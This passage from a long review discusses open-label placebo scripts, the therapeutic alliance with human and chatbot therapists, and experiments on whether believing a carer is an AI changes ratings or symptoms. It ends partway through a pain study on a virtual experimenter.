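The weakest of the four claims is that the placebo effect is powerful. An SMD of 0.39 on self-reports falls between what researchers call small and moderate. The evidence does not show an effect on objective outcomes, although the confidence interval includes the 0.13 that the Cochrane review found when observers rated patients given concealed placebos. Because 61 of the 66 objective outcomes came from studies of healthy people, we know very little about objective effects in patients. Still, a patient who hears "powerful" will probably expect an effect that researchers can easily detect without relying on self-reports.

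The comparison with Pavlov's dogs adds to the problem because, although it describes conditioning reasonably well, it suggests a bodily change. So does the claim in the 2010 trial that placebo pills "produce significant mind-body self-healing processes". Patients could conclude that the disorder itself was healing. That misunderstanding may matter little for irritable bowel syndrome, which doctors judge mainly by its symptoms, but it could be dangerous for asthma, where placebos relieved breathlessness without opening the airways.

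The claim also went beyond the evidence of the time. Kaptchuk and colleagues knew of no earlier randomized trial comparing an open-label placebo with no treatment, so the clinical testing they mentioned to patients must have mostly involved people who did not know what they were taking. They describe their script as an accurate account of what is known, and it did reflect experiments in which placebos had large effects. But their discussion also cites the Cochrane review, which found a much smaller average effect.

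The advice about attitude holds up better. Ashar and colleagues found that patients who expected more at the start did not benefit more. This fits the claim that a positive attitude isn't necessary, but raises doubts about whether having one helps. Their trial also makes it hard to believe that taking pills faithfully is critical, because a single injection did about as well after a month as pills have in other trials.

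Some researchers have changed the wording to admit uncertainty. In the scripts that von Wernsdorff and colleagues collected, one team told women with menopausal hot flushes that only a few studies supported open-label placebos and that nobody knew whether they worked for hot flushes, but invited them to "give it a try" anyway. A team treating fatigue in cancer patients also said it did not know whether an open-label placebo would help.

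In another script, people with depression were told that placebos are roughly 80% as effective as antidepressants. This sounds more precise but is more misleading, because the figure must compare total improvement on placebo with total improvement on the drug. The script therefore presents a placebo response as a placebo effect.

The pooled results can't show whether a more accurate script would still work, because Fendel and colleagues counted an explanation as suggestive if it included even one of the four points. The cautious hot-flush script would therefore fall in the same category as the original. Results from individual studies are mixed on whether the explanation matters at all. In one experiment on pain, an open-label placebo worked better with a rationale than without one, but in a trial with 46 hay fever patients the rationale made no difference. *Open-Label-Placebos can reduce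 pain, but not indigestion during gluten challenge* describes a trial in which people with fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition, had less pain if they expected more from the placebo. However, positive instructions produced only a weak tendency toward higher expectations.

A trial listed as Rhode Island Hospital's *HOnest Placebos With Explanations* may help. It aims to recruit 340 people with chronic pain and compare several explanations with one another, with an unexplained placebo and with no treatment. Until its results are available, an accurate script could say that people who knowingly take placebos report somewhat fewer symptoms on average, that studies have not found reliable physical changes, and that nobody can tell whether a particular person will benefit. This script is less stirring than the original, but there is no good evidence that it would be less effective.

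### Whether it takes a clinician

Patients in both the irritable bowel trial and the back-pain trial spent time with an attentive professional. The comparison group in the irritable bowel trial got the same attention, so attention alone does not explain that result. But the placebo may work only when someone trustworthy recommends it. If so, it would be of little use when recommended by a chatbot.

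*Providing open-label placebos remotely* (Kube, Hofmann and colleagues, 2021) was an early test prompted by the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers had planned to meet people with allergic rhinitis (hay fever) in person. Instead, a psychology student explained the placebo to 54 people by video call. With a randomly chosen half, she was warm, smiled, asked about their lives and sat in front of a bookshelf and personal photographs. With the other half, she was neutral, did not introduce herself and sat in front of a blank wall. About half of each group then received placebo tablets by post and took them for two weeks.

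In Kube and colleagues' trial, everyone's symptoms eased, but the people taking placebos improved no more than the rest. Earlier trials in the same condition had found large effects with face-to-face meetings, so using a video call instead may have weakened the effect. The tablets also took two or three days to arrive, and the effect of the explanation may have faded by then. However, the researchers had planned the trial to detect only a large effect, and with 54 people they could easily have missed one of ordinary size.

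Oddly, after adjustment for symptoms at the start, people who met the warm student improved more than those who met the neutral one if they were taking placebos, but less if they were not. The largest improvement, 3.8 points on an 18-point scale, was among people who got the neutral conversation and no tablets. Perhaps a warm recommendation made people more disappointed to go without tablets. With 13 or 14 people in each group, chance is at least as good an explanation.

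A video call did seem to be enough in another trial. Buergler, Sezer and colleagues (2023), in *Imaginary pills and open-label placebos can reduce test anxiety*, found that open-label placebos reduced students' test anxiety even though all contact was online. They suggest that students may be more used to dealing with people through a screen. Just imagining taking a pill also reduced anxiety, and a chatbot could guide someone through that exercise without anything being sent by post.

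The study closest to care from a machine involved no live contact between the research team and participants. Barnes and Faasse (2026), in *The role of expectations and tailored feedback on the open-label Placebo effect*, recruited healthy Australians through Facebook and analyzed results from 293 of them. Each received a sealed box of either placebo pills or mints, which sounded similar when shaken. Before opening it, participants answered questions about their health and watched two videos that gave the usual explanation of placebo effects. Those who found pills took one a day for 10 days.

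People who took the pills reported fewer negative emotions than those who got mints (SMD about 0.33). They also reported slightly better sleep (SMD about 0.26), but the difference was less than one point on a scale where researchers regard six or more as meaningful. Physical symptoms did not clearly differ. Disappointment is probably not the main explanation, because people in the mint group were on average a little more pleased than disappointed with their assignment. All the outcomes were self-reported, so politeness toward an unseen researcher may have influenced the answers.

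Laboratory studies using the same questionnaires and nearly the same explanation had found larger effects. Contact with a person may therefore increase the effect, but the comparison is weak evidence because no one was randomly assigned to one format or the other.

Barnes and Faasse also tested whether feedback helped, which a chatbot could easily provide. Halfway through and at the end, they showed some of the people taking pills graphs of how much their scores had improved. The numbers were real, unlike the invented feedback in the Basel smartphone study described earlier, but the graphs included only scores that had improved. This was meant to avoid a nocebo effect, but it also made the overall picture flattering. The graphs brought no clear benefit. People's initial expectations didn't explain how they felt on day five, but their expectations on day five did help explain how they felt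 on day 10. This may be because people had begun to learn from experience, or because those who already felt better expected to go on feeling better.

No published trial appears to have had a conversational AI offer an open-label placebo. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* (Druart, Faria and colleagues, 2026) is a plan to review the comparison treatments in trials of these chatbots. The researchers had not begun the full screening of studies when they submitted the plan.

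The automated study makes it plausible that a chatbot's explanation could have a small effect on mood, at least in healthy people. But people can ask a chatbot questions, which they can't do with a video. Someone offered a placebo will want to know whether it will work for them, and the four points don't include an answer. A chatbot would have to compose its reply on the spot, so nobody could check every word beforehand, as the researchers in Australia could with their videos.

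## The therapeutic alliance, and whether one can form with a machine

Trials of open-label placebos have not settled how much the effect depends on the person who recommends the pill. Psychotherapists have likewise long argued over how much patients' recovery depends on their relationship with the therapist, known as the therapeutic alliance. Most researchers who study the alliance use psychologist Edward Bordin's division of it into goals, tasks and bond, according to *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome*.

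Suppose a woman has stopped taking buses because of panic attacks. She and her therapist agree on the goal of riding the bus to work again, and on the task of practicing by riding one stop and then two. The bond is her trust in the therapist and her sense that the therapist cares how the ride goes. She could have one part without the others. For example, she might like her therapist but privately think the bus rides are pointless.

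### Measuring the alliance

Researchers usually measure the alliance with the Working Alliance Inventory. Its short version has 12 statements, which patients rate from 1 to 5. One reads "My therapist and I work together to set therapy goals." Others are about whether the exercises seem useful, and whether the therapist likes and respects the patient. Some researchers add up the ratings, for a total between 12 and 60, and others report the average.

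Patients who report a stronger alliance tend to do better. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018), in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, combined 295 studies covering more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome. Alliance is associated with about 8% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 3% for patients' expectations at the start of therapy. Only 2% of the studies found that a stronger alliance went with worse outcomes. The correlation was almost the same for internet-based therapy, at 0.275, but such therapy often includes a human who writes to the patient.

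The correlation does not show whether the alliance or the improvement comes first. *Psychotherapy Works* notes that most of the studies measured the alliance only once, during therapy. By then, some patients had probably begun to feel better and thought more highly of their therapists as a result.

Researchers can learn more by measuring alliance and symptoms repeatedly in the same patients. *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden*, a paper on how to teach the alliance, describes a meta-analysis that did this for the first seven sessions. Higher alliance ratings were associated with lower symptoms, and each seemed to influence the other. Comparing patients with themselves rules out the possibility that agreeable people give high ratings and also recover well, but it doesn't rule out outside events, such as a new job, that improve both a patient's mood and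 their opinion of their therapist.

The same paper cites evidence that differences in alliance between therapists matter more to results than differences between one therapist's patients. Therapists who form better alliances on average also get better results. This evidence is the most relevant to chatbots, since a chatbot is in effect one therapist with a very large number of patients.

### Experiments that varied the relationship

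In 2008, before their open-label trial, Kaptchuk and colleagues tested the therapeutic relationship directly in patients with irritable bowel syndrome. *Healing in a Social Context* (Wampold, 2021) describes the trial. One group received only their usual treatment. The other two also had sham acupuncture twice a week for three weeks, with a device that seems to pierce the skin but doesn't. For one of these groups, the acupuncturists explained the procedure matter-of-factly and showed no particular warmth. For the other, the same acupuncturists first spent about 45 minutes asking about the patient's symptoms, how the illness affected daily life and what the patient thought had caused it. They were not allowed to give advice.

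After three weeks, 3% of the usual-treatment group reported moderate or substantial improvement, compared with 20% after the businesslike acupuncture and 37% after the warm version. Subtracting the 3% leaves placebo effects of 17 and 34 percentage points, so the conversation doubled the effect. Patients who got more warmth also got more time, so the trial can't separate the effect of warmth from that of time, which a chatbot can at least provide.

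Wampold also describes a trial in chronic back pain that gave patients real or sham electrical stimulation from either a reserved or an attentive therapist. Patients got more relief from both when the therapist was attentive, which suggests that a good relationship adds to real treatment as well as to placebos. In a large depression trial, differences between psychiatrists accounted for about 9% of the variation in outcomes, and the difference between drug and placebo for about 3%. Wampold attributes this to how the psychiatrists dealt with their patients. But unless the trial randomized patients to psychiatrists as well as to pills, some psychiatrists may have had patients who were easier to treat.

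In 2017, Howe and colleagues tested whether a doctor's warmth and competence change the effect of a placebo. They pricked volunteers' skin with histamine, which raises an itchy bump, and then applied a placebo cream that they said would reduce the reaction. The doctor was either warm or cold, and either competent or clumsy. The warm doctor used the volunteer's name, made eye contact, smiled and sat close by in a room with calming posters. The competent doctor explained things fluently and made no mistakes. According to Wampold, the bump shrank fastest with the warm, competent doctor and slowest with the cold, clumsy one.

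This result stands out because the bump is a physical measure, whereas placebos mostly change what people report. But a mild skin reaction is very different from a disease. The best and worst doctors also differed in both warmth and competence, so comparing them does not show how well competence would work without warmth. A chatbot can explain things fluently and use someone's name, but it cannot smile or pull up a chair.

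Psychotherapy consists mostly of explanations and exercises, so the closest test would use a placebo of that kind. *Effects and Components of Placebos with a Psychological Treatment Rationale* (Gaab, Kossowsky and colleagues, 2019) reports three such experiments with 421 healthy students. Everyone watched a silent video of moving green shapes. The experimenters told some students that green would activate "early conditioned emotional schemata" and so improve how they felt, and cited invented evidence for this. They told the others that the video was only there to fill the time. Some experimenters were friendly and empathetic, and others were neutral and technical.

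The table shows how much each group improved, in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean that people got slightly worse.

| What students received | First experiment: mood just after the video | Second experiment: stress about three days later | Third experiment: stress at the final follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral experimenter, no explanation | 0.03 | −0.22 | −0.01 |
| Friendly experimenter, no explanation | not tested | not tested | −0.01 |
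| Neutral experimenter, explanation | 0.00 | −0.19 | −0.23 |
| Friendly experimenter, explanation | 0.68 | 1.19 | 0.40 |

Only the students who got both the explanation and the friendly experimenter improved on these measures. The one exception was calmness, which students also rated in the first experiment. It rose by 0.68 with the explanation alone, compared with 0.91 with both.

The timing was less consistent. In the second experiment, the benefit was large after three days and much smaller at the follow-up, a week after the second session. In the third, the groups did not clearly differ after three days, but the benefit appeared at the follow-up. The experimenters also knew which story they were telling, and all the outcomes were self-reported. The general pattern is believable because it appeared three times, but the effect sizes in the table are unreliable.

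How friendliness helped is less clear. In the first experiment, students with the friendly experimenter rated the experimenter more highly than students with the neutral one did, but they expected no more from the video. So a good relationship may help in some way besides raising expectations. If so, a chatbot that gives a good explanation but builds no rapport might achieve little.

### How people rate chatbots

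People report some therapeutic alliance with chatbots on the usual questionnaire. In *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,205 people with signs of anxiety or depression who had installed Wysa, an app that teaches techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), within the previous five days. These users rated the alliance at 3.64 out of 5 on average. The average was higher three days later, but only 226 people answered again, and those who disliked the app had probably stopped using it.

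A 2021 study of Woebot, another CBT chatbot, reported its result in its title, *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*. All of its authors worked for Woebot's maker, and some of the Wysa researchers worked for Wysa's. The review *Artificial intelligence in mental health care* puts the average rating for chatbots across studies at about 3.36, which it describes as close to the ratings people give human CBT therapists.

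Those figures come largely from older chatbots with scripted replies. Generative chatbots seem to do about as well. Users of Therabot, whose symptoms fell during its trial, reported an alliance similar to that with a human therapist, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders*. The newer systems did not clearly outscore the old ones, which is a little surprising. Perhaps the questionnaire is not very sensitive to the quality of the conversation.

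Users scored the bond higher than goals and tasks, so they were more willing to say that the program liked and respected them than that it was working with them toward something. Wysa's users gave the bond 3.98, compared with 3.64 overall. Since each part has four statements, goals and tasks must have averaged about (3 × 3.64 − 3.98) ÷ 2 = 3.47. The review's figures show the same pattern, with 3.80 for the bond and about 3.14 for the rest. This is odd because a program might be expected to be good at agreeing on tasks and poor at forming a bond, and *Anna vs. Judith*, a trial of two AI therapies for social anxiety, describes the bond with AI as limited.

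### A trial that linked alliance to improvement

A high rating matters for care only if it is linked to getting better. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues looked for such a link in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (JAMA Network Open, 2026), a randomized trial with 995 distressed university students in Israel. For 12 weeks, one group used Kai, a generative chatbot that works through messaging apps and offers conversation, daily check-ins and exercises. A second attended weekly 90-minute group therapy sessions with a psychologist and about 20 students. The third was on a waitlist.

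At the end, anxiety was about 2.2 points lower in the Kai group than in either of the other groups, on a scale from 0 to 21. Depression was 2.0 points lower than in the waitlist group, and symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ. With standard deviations near 5, the anxiety difference is an SMD of a little over 0.4.

A companion paper, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), helps explain the anxiety result. It reports averages for 977 students under the same trial registration. Anxiety fell by 0.9 points with Kai and rose by 1.2 points in both other groups, so more than half of the difference came from the other students getting worse, during what Shoshani calls a period of national stress. It is strange that 12 sessions with a psychologist did no more for anxiety than a waitlist,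 and this makes Kai's advantage over the psychologist a modest achievement.

Dolan (2026) reports in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* that the students rated Kai as warm and as professional as the group therapists. Dolan also notes that Shoshani is chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai.

To connect these ratings with symptoms, the researchers used a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of a link between two things runs through a third. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) gives the steps:

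- Students who rated the alliance one standard deviation higher used Kai more, by 0.31 standard deviations.
- Students who used Kai one standard deviation more had symptoms that improved more, by 0.58 standard deviations.
- Multiplying the two gives 0.31 × 0.58 = 0.18, the improvement associated with a stronger alliance by way of greater use.

The paper's abstract attaches the 0.58 to the alliance itself, but the multiplication works only if it belongs to use, as ReachMD has it.

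Students may have improved because they liked Kai and so used it more. The researchers hypothesized this in advance, which counts in its favor. But they randomized only whether students got Kai and didn't vary how warm it was, so the analysis within the Kai group is correlational. Students who were motivated to get better may have written more, improved more and rated Kai more generously.

The timing of the measurements is a further problem. *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (ISRCTN, 2025), the trial's registry entry, describes a plan to measure use throughout the 12 weeks but to ask about the alliance only at the end. A rating given in week 12 can't have caused messages sent in week 2. Students may have felt warmth toward the program from the start and reported it later, but the data are equally consistent with students warming to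 it after it had helped them.

The questionnaire also did not measure agreement on goals or tasks, which is part of what "alliance" means. Its 15 items covered warmth, empathy and professionalism, which are close to the two qualities that Howe and colleagues varied.

### What a high score means

The best reason to be careful with these scores comes from an experiment that involved no conversation. In *Photorealistic avatars can help to improve treatment outcome expectations*, Bauermann and Rief (2026) asked 484 healthy people to imagine that they were depressed and had heard that therapy rarely helps for long. Half then watched a recording, just over a minute long, of a therapist expressing sympathy, and the other half watched a computer-generated copy of her with the same face and voice. In a second recording, the therapist or her avatar told them that treatments for depression help most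 people.

After the first video, people who had seen the human rated the alliance at about 45 out of 60, and those who had seen the avatar rated it at about 41, a gap of about half a standard deviation. Ratings then fell by about 4 points when the avatar followed the human, and rose by more than 2 when the human followed the avatar. Expectations followed a similar pattern, recovering most when the human delivered the encouraging second message and slipping slightly when the avatar took over from her. Patients whom a clinic moves from a person to a program might feel the same disappointment, although a switch between two short videos is much more abrupt.

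Bauermann and Rief can't tell whether people rated the avatar lower because it was artificial or because its face moved repetitively and out of time with the words. Some participants weren't sure whether they had watched a human or an avatar, despite being told. In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) separated the true source of written feedback from what patients were told about it, which Bauermann and Rief did not attempt.

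The absolute scores are more informative than the gap between them. Divided by 12, the avatar's 41 points are about 3.4 out of 5, and the human's 45 about 3.8. Wysa's 3.64 after several days of use falls between them, and the review's average of 3.36 for chatbots is about the same as the avatar's score. Yet participants in the experiment could not have set goals with a recording. They may have been rating the therapy they were asked to imagine, and the German questionnaire was not identical to the one used for Wysa. Even so, if a one-minute sympathetic recording scores as high as a chatbot, the score can't be good evidence that the chatbot's users have formed a working relationship with it.

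Some of the statements also change their meaning when the therapist is a program. Whether a human therapist likes a client depends on what the therapist feels, so the client can be wrong about it. It is unclear what would make it true that Wysa likes a user. Users may instead answer a question they can judge, such as whether the program was polite or helpful. This substitution is even easier with the statements about tasks, since someone who had read a good self-help book could also agree that the exercises offered a new way of looking at a problem. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a survey of chatbot users, people with higher alliance scores used chatbots somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.26). This result would be expected whether the score measured a bond or usefulness.

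None of this would trouble someone who thinks the alliance is simply what the patient experiences. On that view, a patient who feels understood has a bond, whatever is going on inside the carer. Some experimental evidence supports this. Czerniak, Biegon and colleagues (2016), in *Manipulating the Placebo Response in Experimental Pain by Altering Doctor's Performance Style*, had an actor play a doctor for 122 healthy volunteers, who put a hand in icy water before and after he gave them a placebo cream. In one script, he typed, barely looked up and took a phone call. In the other, written by a theater director who had studied healing rituals, he was attentive, touched the volunteer's hand and spoke confidently about the cream. The two visits lasted about equally long. After the cream, volunteers who had met the attentive doctor took longer to feel pain, though the difference appeared only among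 those who responded to the placebo at all.

The actor's concern worked even though it was scripted. This is good evidence that a warm manner can affect brief pain, at least, even when the carer feels nothing. Some people may even find it easier to confide in a carer that feels nothing. *Anna vs. Judith* suggests that patients disclose more to an AI because they know it cannot judge them. That would be a benefit, but a questionnaire about mutual respect is a poor way to detect it because it comes from the lack of a human relationship.

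The experience-based view fits the bond better than it fits the other two parts of the alliance. Whether a carer shares a goal depends partly on what the carer goes on to do. If the woman with panic attacks tells a chatbot that she wants to ride the bus again, it should still be helping her work toward that a week later, even on a day when she would rather hear that staying home is fine. Researchers could check this in the transcripts without asking how she feels about the chatbot or settling what, if anything, it experiences. With human therapists, Flückiger and colleagues found that the link between alliance and outcome was similar whoever rated the alliance, which suggests that observers can detect something relevant to outcome.

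Researchers could test the bond's effect directly by randomizing people to a warm or a neutral version of the same chatbot, with the same exercises, and comparing their symptoms. The actor's success does not predict the result, because his volunteers thought he was a doctor.

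## What changes when people believe the carer is an AI

People who use a chatbot usually know that it is a program, and knowing this may weaken the effect of what it writes. To test this, researchers keep the words of a message the same and change its *believed source*, which is whether the reader thinks it came from a human or an AI, regardless of where it actually came from. These experiments clearly show that the believed source changes how people rate a message, but whether it changes their symptoms is much less clear.

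### Ratings of the same words

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described emotional situations, and an AI wrote an empathetic reply to each. The researchers labeled some replies as human and others as AI. People who believed a human wrote the reply rated it as more empathetic and supportive. They also reported more positive emotions and fewer negative ones. The difference persisted when the researchers varied the length of the replies, the delay before they arrived and the language model that wrote them.

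Most of the difference came from replies that emphasized caring about the person and sharing their feelings. "I'm so sorry you're going through this" is partly a statement about the writer's feelings, so readers who think the writer is a program have a reason to discount it. An accurate summary of someone's problem shows understanding whoever wrote it.

Some participants who saw the human label suspected, without prompting, that the person had used AI, and they also found the reply less empathetic and supportive. The researchers did not assign these suspicions, so weak replies may have caused the suspicion as well as the low ratings. The finding is still relevant to doctors who send AI-drafted messages under their own names.

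The gap may arise because people rate replies higher when they know a human wrote them, rather than lower when they know an AI did. Hlynsson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment on replies to mental health questions, in which revealing the source raised the ratings of human replies and left those of AI replies largely unchanged. If that is typical, telling users that a chatbot is an AI has little effect on how they rate its replies, but they miss some comfort that they would get from thinking a person had written to them.

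Labels can also describe what kind of AI people are dealing with. In a 2023 experiment by Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, people gave higher ratings to a chatbot that they thought was designed to be caring. The researchers told other participants that the chatbot had no motives, or that it was manipulative. The descriptions had more effect with a sophisticated chatbot than with a simple one, and fewer than half of those told it was manipulative believed it.

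When the wording differs as well as the label, people can still rate replies labelled as AI higher than human ones. In January 2026, Joshua Wenger and colleagues published four studies in which people chose between an empathetic reply from a human and one from ChatGPT. They chose the human 57 to 62% of the time. Yet they rated ChatGPT's replies as more empathetic and more validating, and said those replies made them feel more heard, even if they preferred a human. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* finds that readers in recent research rate AI wording as more empathetic than human wording, but rate any text lower if they think an AI wrote it. In Wenger's studies, the better wording seems to have affected ratings more than the label did.

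### Sham AI and expected performance

Many people expect AI to be good at tasks, so an AI label does not lower every expectation. Several experiments have tested whether falsely believing that an AI is helping has a placebo effect on people's performance.

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, asked people to unscramble 20 words online. They told one group that an AI would make the puzzles easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers. They told a second group that an AI would read their stress from their webcam and adjust the difficulty accordingly. A third group expected no adjustment. All three groups got the same words, and the difficulty was never adjusted.

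Among the 255 people in the analysis, those who expected adjustments based on their mistakes predicted better performance than the third group did, and afterwards they still thought they had done better. The webcam story, though more impressive, did not clearly raise expectations. Neither story changed how many puzzles people solved, which averaged about 70%. In a second experiment, 100 people worked both with and without the supposed webcam AI. They rated their performance higher with it but made no fewer errors. Kosch and colleagues also report that people who expected more solved more puzzles. That correlation is weak evidence of a placebo effect, because people who are good at puzzles have good reason to expect more.

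In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tried to produce a nocebo effect. Their 64 participants had to identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second, while electrodes on their fingers supposedly measured their stress for an AI. Half read that the AI had improved earlier users' performance and reduced their stress. The other half read that it had worsened performance, increased stress, and was unreliable and risky. Everyone then did the task once with the AI "active" and once with it "inactive", but there was no AI in either case.

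Both groups expected to do better with the AI switched on. A second study, with 95 people, confirmed that the negative description did not lower expectations. Participants also performed somewhat better when they thought the AI was active, and a mathematical model of their responses suggested they were taking in information faster. This hints at an effect on behavior as well as opinions, but people may simply have tried harder when they thought a machine was adapting to them.

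These experiments show that a short description does not easily overturn what people already believe about AI. Participants in Kloft's studies trusted AI to help with a task even after reading that it would not. Patients also come to treatment with beliefs about AI, which tend to be less favorable.

### A nine-week trial with true and false labels

The Swedish trial by Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, introduced in the previous section, is the most direct test of whether people's beliefs about the source of their care affect their symptoms. It included 263 adults with social anxiety disorder. Most worked through a nine-week online CBT course, which taught them about anxiety and had them practice facing situations they feared. Four of the six groups received written feedback about once a week, after handing in their homework.

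A human wrote the feedback for two of these groups and an AI wrote it for the other two. Within each pair, the researchers told one group the truth about the source and misled the other. A fifth group took the course without feedback, and a sixth was on a waitlist. Each group had about 44 people.

Thirteen therapists wrote the human feedback, ten of them psychology students in their last semester of clinical training. They didn't know which label a participant had seen, so they could not adjust their tone to match it. For the other groups, an OpenAI language model drafted each message and a licensed psychologist checked it. The psychologist never changed a word but could have stopped a bad message.

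All participants had agreed in advance that the researchers might mislead them about parts of the treatment. At the end, the researchers offered to reveal who had written the feedback, but only about 20% of participants wanted to know.

Before anyone was assigned to a group, 349 applicants rated how credible the treatment seemed, once imagining feedback from a human therapist and once imagining feedback from an AI. The average rating was 35.0 for the human version and 30.0 for the AI version, a standardized mean difference of 0.72. Seventy-four percent found the human version more credible, and 14% found the AI version more credible. People tend to contrast two versions when they rate both, so the gap might have been smaller if each applicant had rated only one.

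This skepticism had no visible consequences. The main measure was a social anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 68, and participants started at about 40. After nine weeks, people who had taken the course scored 13.6 points lower than people on the waitlist, an SMD of 1.23. Among them, those told that their feedback came from an AI finished 0.7 points lower than those told that it came from a human, a difference well within the range of chance. The two groups' ratings of the therapeutic alliance did not clearly differ either. There was also no sign of a nocebo effect, since both groups reported about four unwanted effects of treatment, such as feeling more anxious or stressed.

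The true source made no clear difference either. People who received AI feedback finished 1.2 points higher than those who received human feedback, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.6 points lower to 5.9 points higher. The researchers had decided to call AI feedback no worse than human feedback if they could rule out a disadvantage of more than 3.3 points, but they could not. In a further analysis, the estimated chance that AI feedback was worse by more than that margin was about 17%.

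The trial also provides some evidence on whether the alliance leads to improvement or follows it. Among 86 people with enough data, those who rated the alliance higher in one phase of treatment had slightly fewer symptoms in the next, while symptoms did not predict later alliance. This fits the view that the relationship helps people recover, but Hlynsson and colleagues acknowledge that the effect would not remain statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

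### Why the Swedish result is weak

This trial has too little data to show that patients do not care whether an AI is treating them. The researchers planned to recruit 480 people but stopped early, and only 96 of the 176 people in the feedback groups completed the final questionnaire. As a result, the confidence interval for the effect of the AI label is wide, running from 5.5 points better to 4.1 points worse. Divided by the standard deviation of 11.07, those limits are SMDs of 0.50 better and 0.37 worse. The average placebo effect in the Cochrane review was 0.23, so the trial could have missed harm from the AI label as large as the benefit of a typical placebo.

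The labels also convinced few people. At the end of treatment, participants rated who they thought had written their feedback, from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human).

| Who wrote the feedback | Source the researchers named | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 58.3 |
| Human | AI | 30.4 |
| AI | Human | 34.8 |
| AI | AI | 22.3 |

Only the people who received human feedback and were told so leaned toward thinking that a human had written it, and even they were not sure. On average, the human label raised the rating by 20 points, a fifth of the distance from certainty that an AI wrote the feedback to certainty that a human did. If symptoms respond in proportion to belief, a complete shift between those certainties would have five times the effect of these labels, but the confidence interval would also be five times as wide, too wide to be useful. The ratings are also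 uncertain because people gave them after nine weeks, and some may have credited a human because they felt better.

The feedback also did not clearly help, which is a more basic problem. People who received it finished about one point worse than people who took the course alone, though only 20 of the 44 people in the latter group provided final data. If written comments add little to a good course, patients' beliefs about who wrote them can hardly matter. Those beliefs could matter more in a conversation with a chatbot, where there may be no course and the messages are most of the treatment.

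The result looks surprising next to the escitalopram trial in social anxiety, where a false description of the drug roughly halved the improvement, but that description led patients to believe their treatment would not work. Everyone who took the Swedish course knew it was real CBT. The deception concerned only who wrote the comments, so participants could think an AI had written their feedback and still expect to get better.

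The researchers registered the trial in April 2026, eight months after they began screening people, so readers cannot check the registered plan against one made before screening began. One of the researchers, Per Carlbring, has received fees from OpenAI in the past three years.

### Human counselors presented as an AI

In a Chinese trial, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026, *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*) assigned 90 anxious young adults to a chatbot, a human counselor or no treatment. The treated groups had two one-hour text sessions a week for four weeks, and the researchers led both to believe they were talking to an AI. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is far behind current models. The counselors were undergraduates who had trained for three months, partly in how an AI writes. None of their clients voiced suspicion before the researchers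 revealed the deception.

The trial compared human and chatbot care among people who all believed they were talking to a machine. It can't show the effect of that belief, because both groups held it. On a scale of perceived benefit from 15 to 75, people who unknowingly talked to a human averaged 63.7 and people who talked to the chatbot averaged 54.0, a standardised mean difference of about 0.95. So believing the carer is an AI doesn't prevent people from noticing better care. In interviews, people in the human group were optimistic about the future of AI therapy.

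The effect on anxiety was less clear. On a scale from 0 to 21, anxiety fell by 3.6 points with the hidden humans and 1.9 with the chatbot, but neither group finished clearly better than the people who got no treatment. An earlier version of the paper reported a statistically significant advantage for the humans over no treatment. A referee, Cordos, objected in *Review Reports* that it left out the people who had dropped out. Once the researchers included these three people, the advantage was no longer significant. The researchers had also chosen the study's 90 participants from a larger project by criteria they had not registered in advance.

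A second, anonymous referee noted that counselors who imitate an AI may hold back the warmth and flexibility that make human therapy different. The interviews support this, since some clients found the humans' replies mechanical. The trial therefore probably understates how well the same counselors would do if they worked openly as humans. A fourth group with openly human counselors would have tested this, and would also have isolated the effect of believing the counselor is an AI.

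People in the chatbot group also said they worried less about privacy and stigma and found it easier to open up. This advantage could be especially large for people with social anxiety, which is mostly a fear of being judged. If the AI label in the Swedish trial relieved some patients and discouraged others, the two effects could have canceled out, leaving an average difference near zero.

### Pain relief from a screen

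Pain experiments can measure a symptom within an hour, so patients have less time to drop out or be influenced by other events. In *A virtual experimenter does not increase placebo hypoalgesia* (Horing, Beadle and colleagues, 2020), 54 students held a hand in painfully hot water five times, for one minute each time. They then went into another room, where a computer gave them instructions, and half an hour later they repeated the test.

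Some students read the instructions on a large screen while a recorded voice spoke them. Others heard the same recording from "Dr. Halsey", a life-sized animated character that turned to keep facing them. In each format, the computer told some students they would get a painkiller, but a machine dispensed a lactose pill. It told the rest they would get no treatment. The human experimenter who ran the pain tests did not know what each student had received.

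The table shows how far students' pain ratings, out of 100, fell between the two tests. Students gave the ratings while their hands were in the water.

| How the instructions came | With placebo pill | Without treatment | Placebo effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and voice | 8.0 | 0.6 | 7.4 |
| Animated character | 4.2 | 6.4 | −2.2 |

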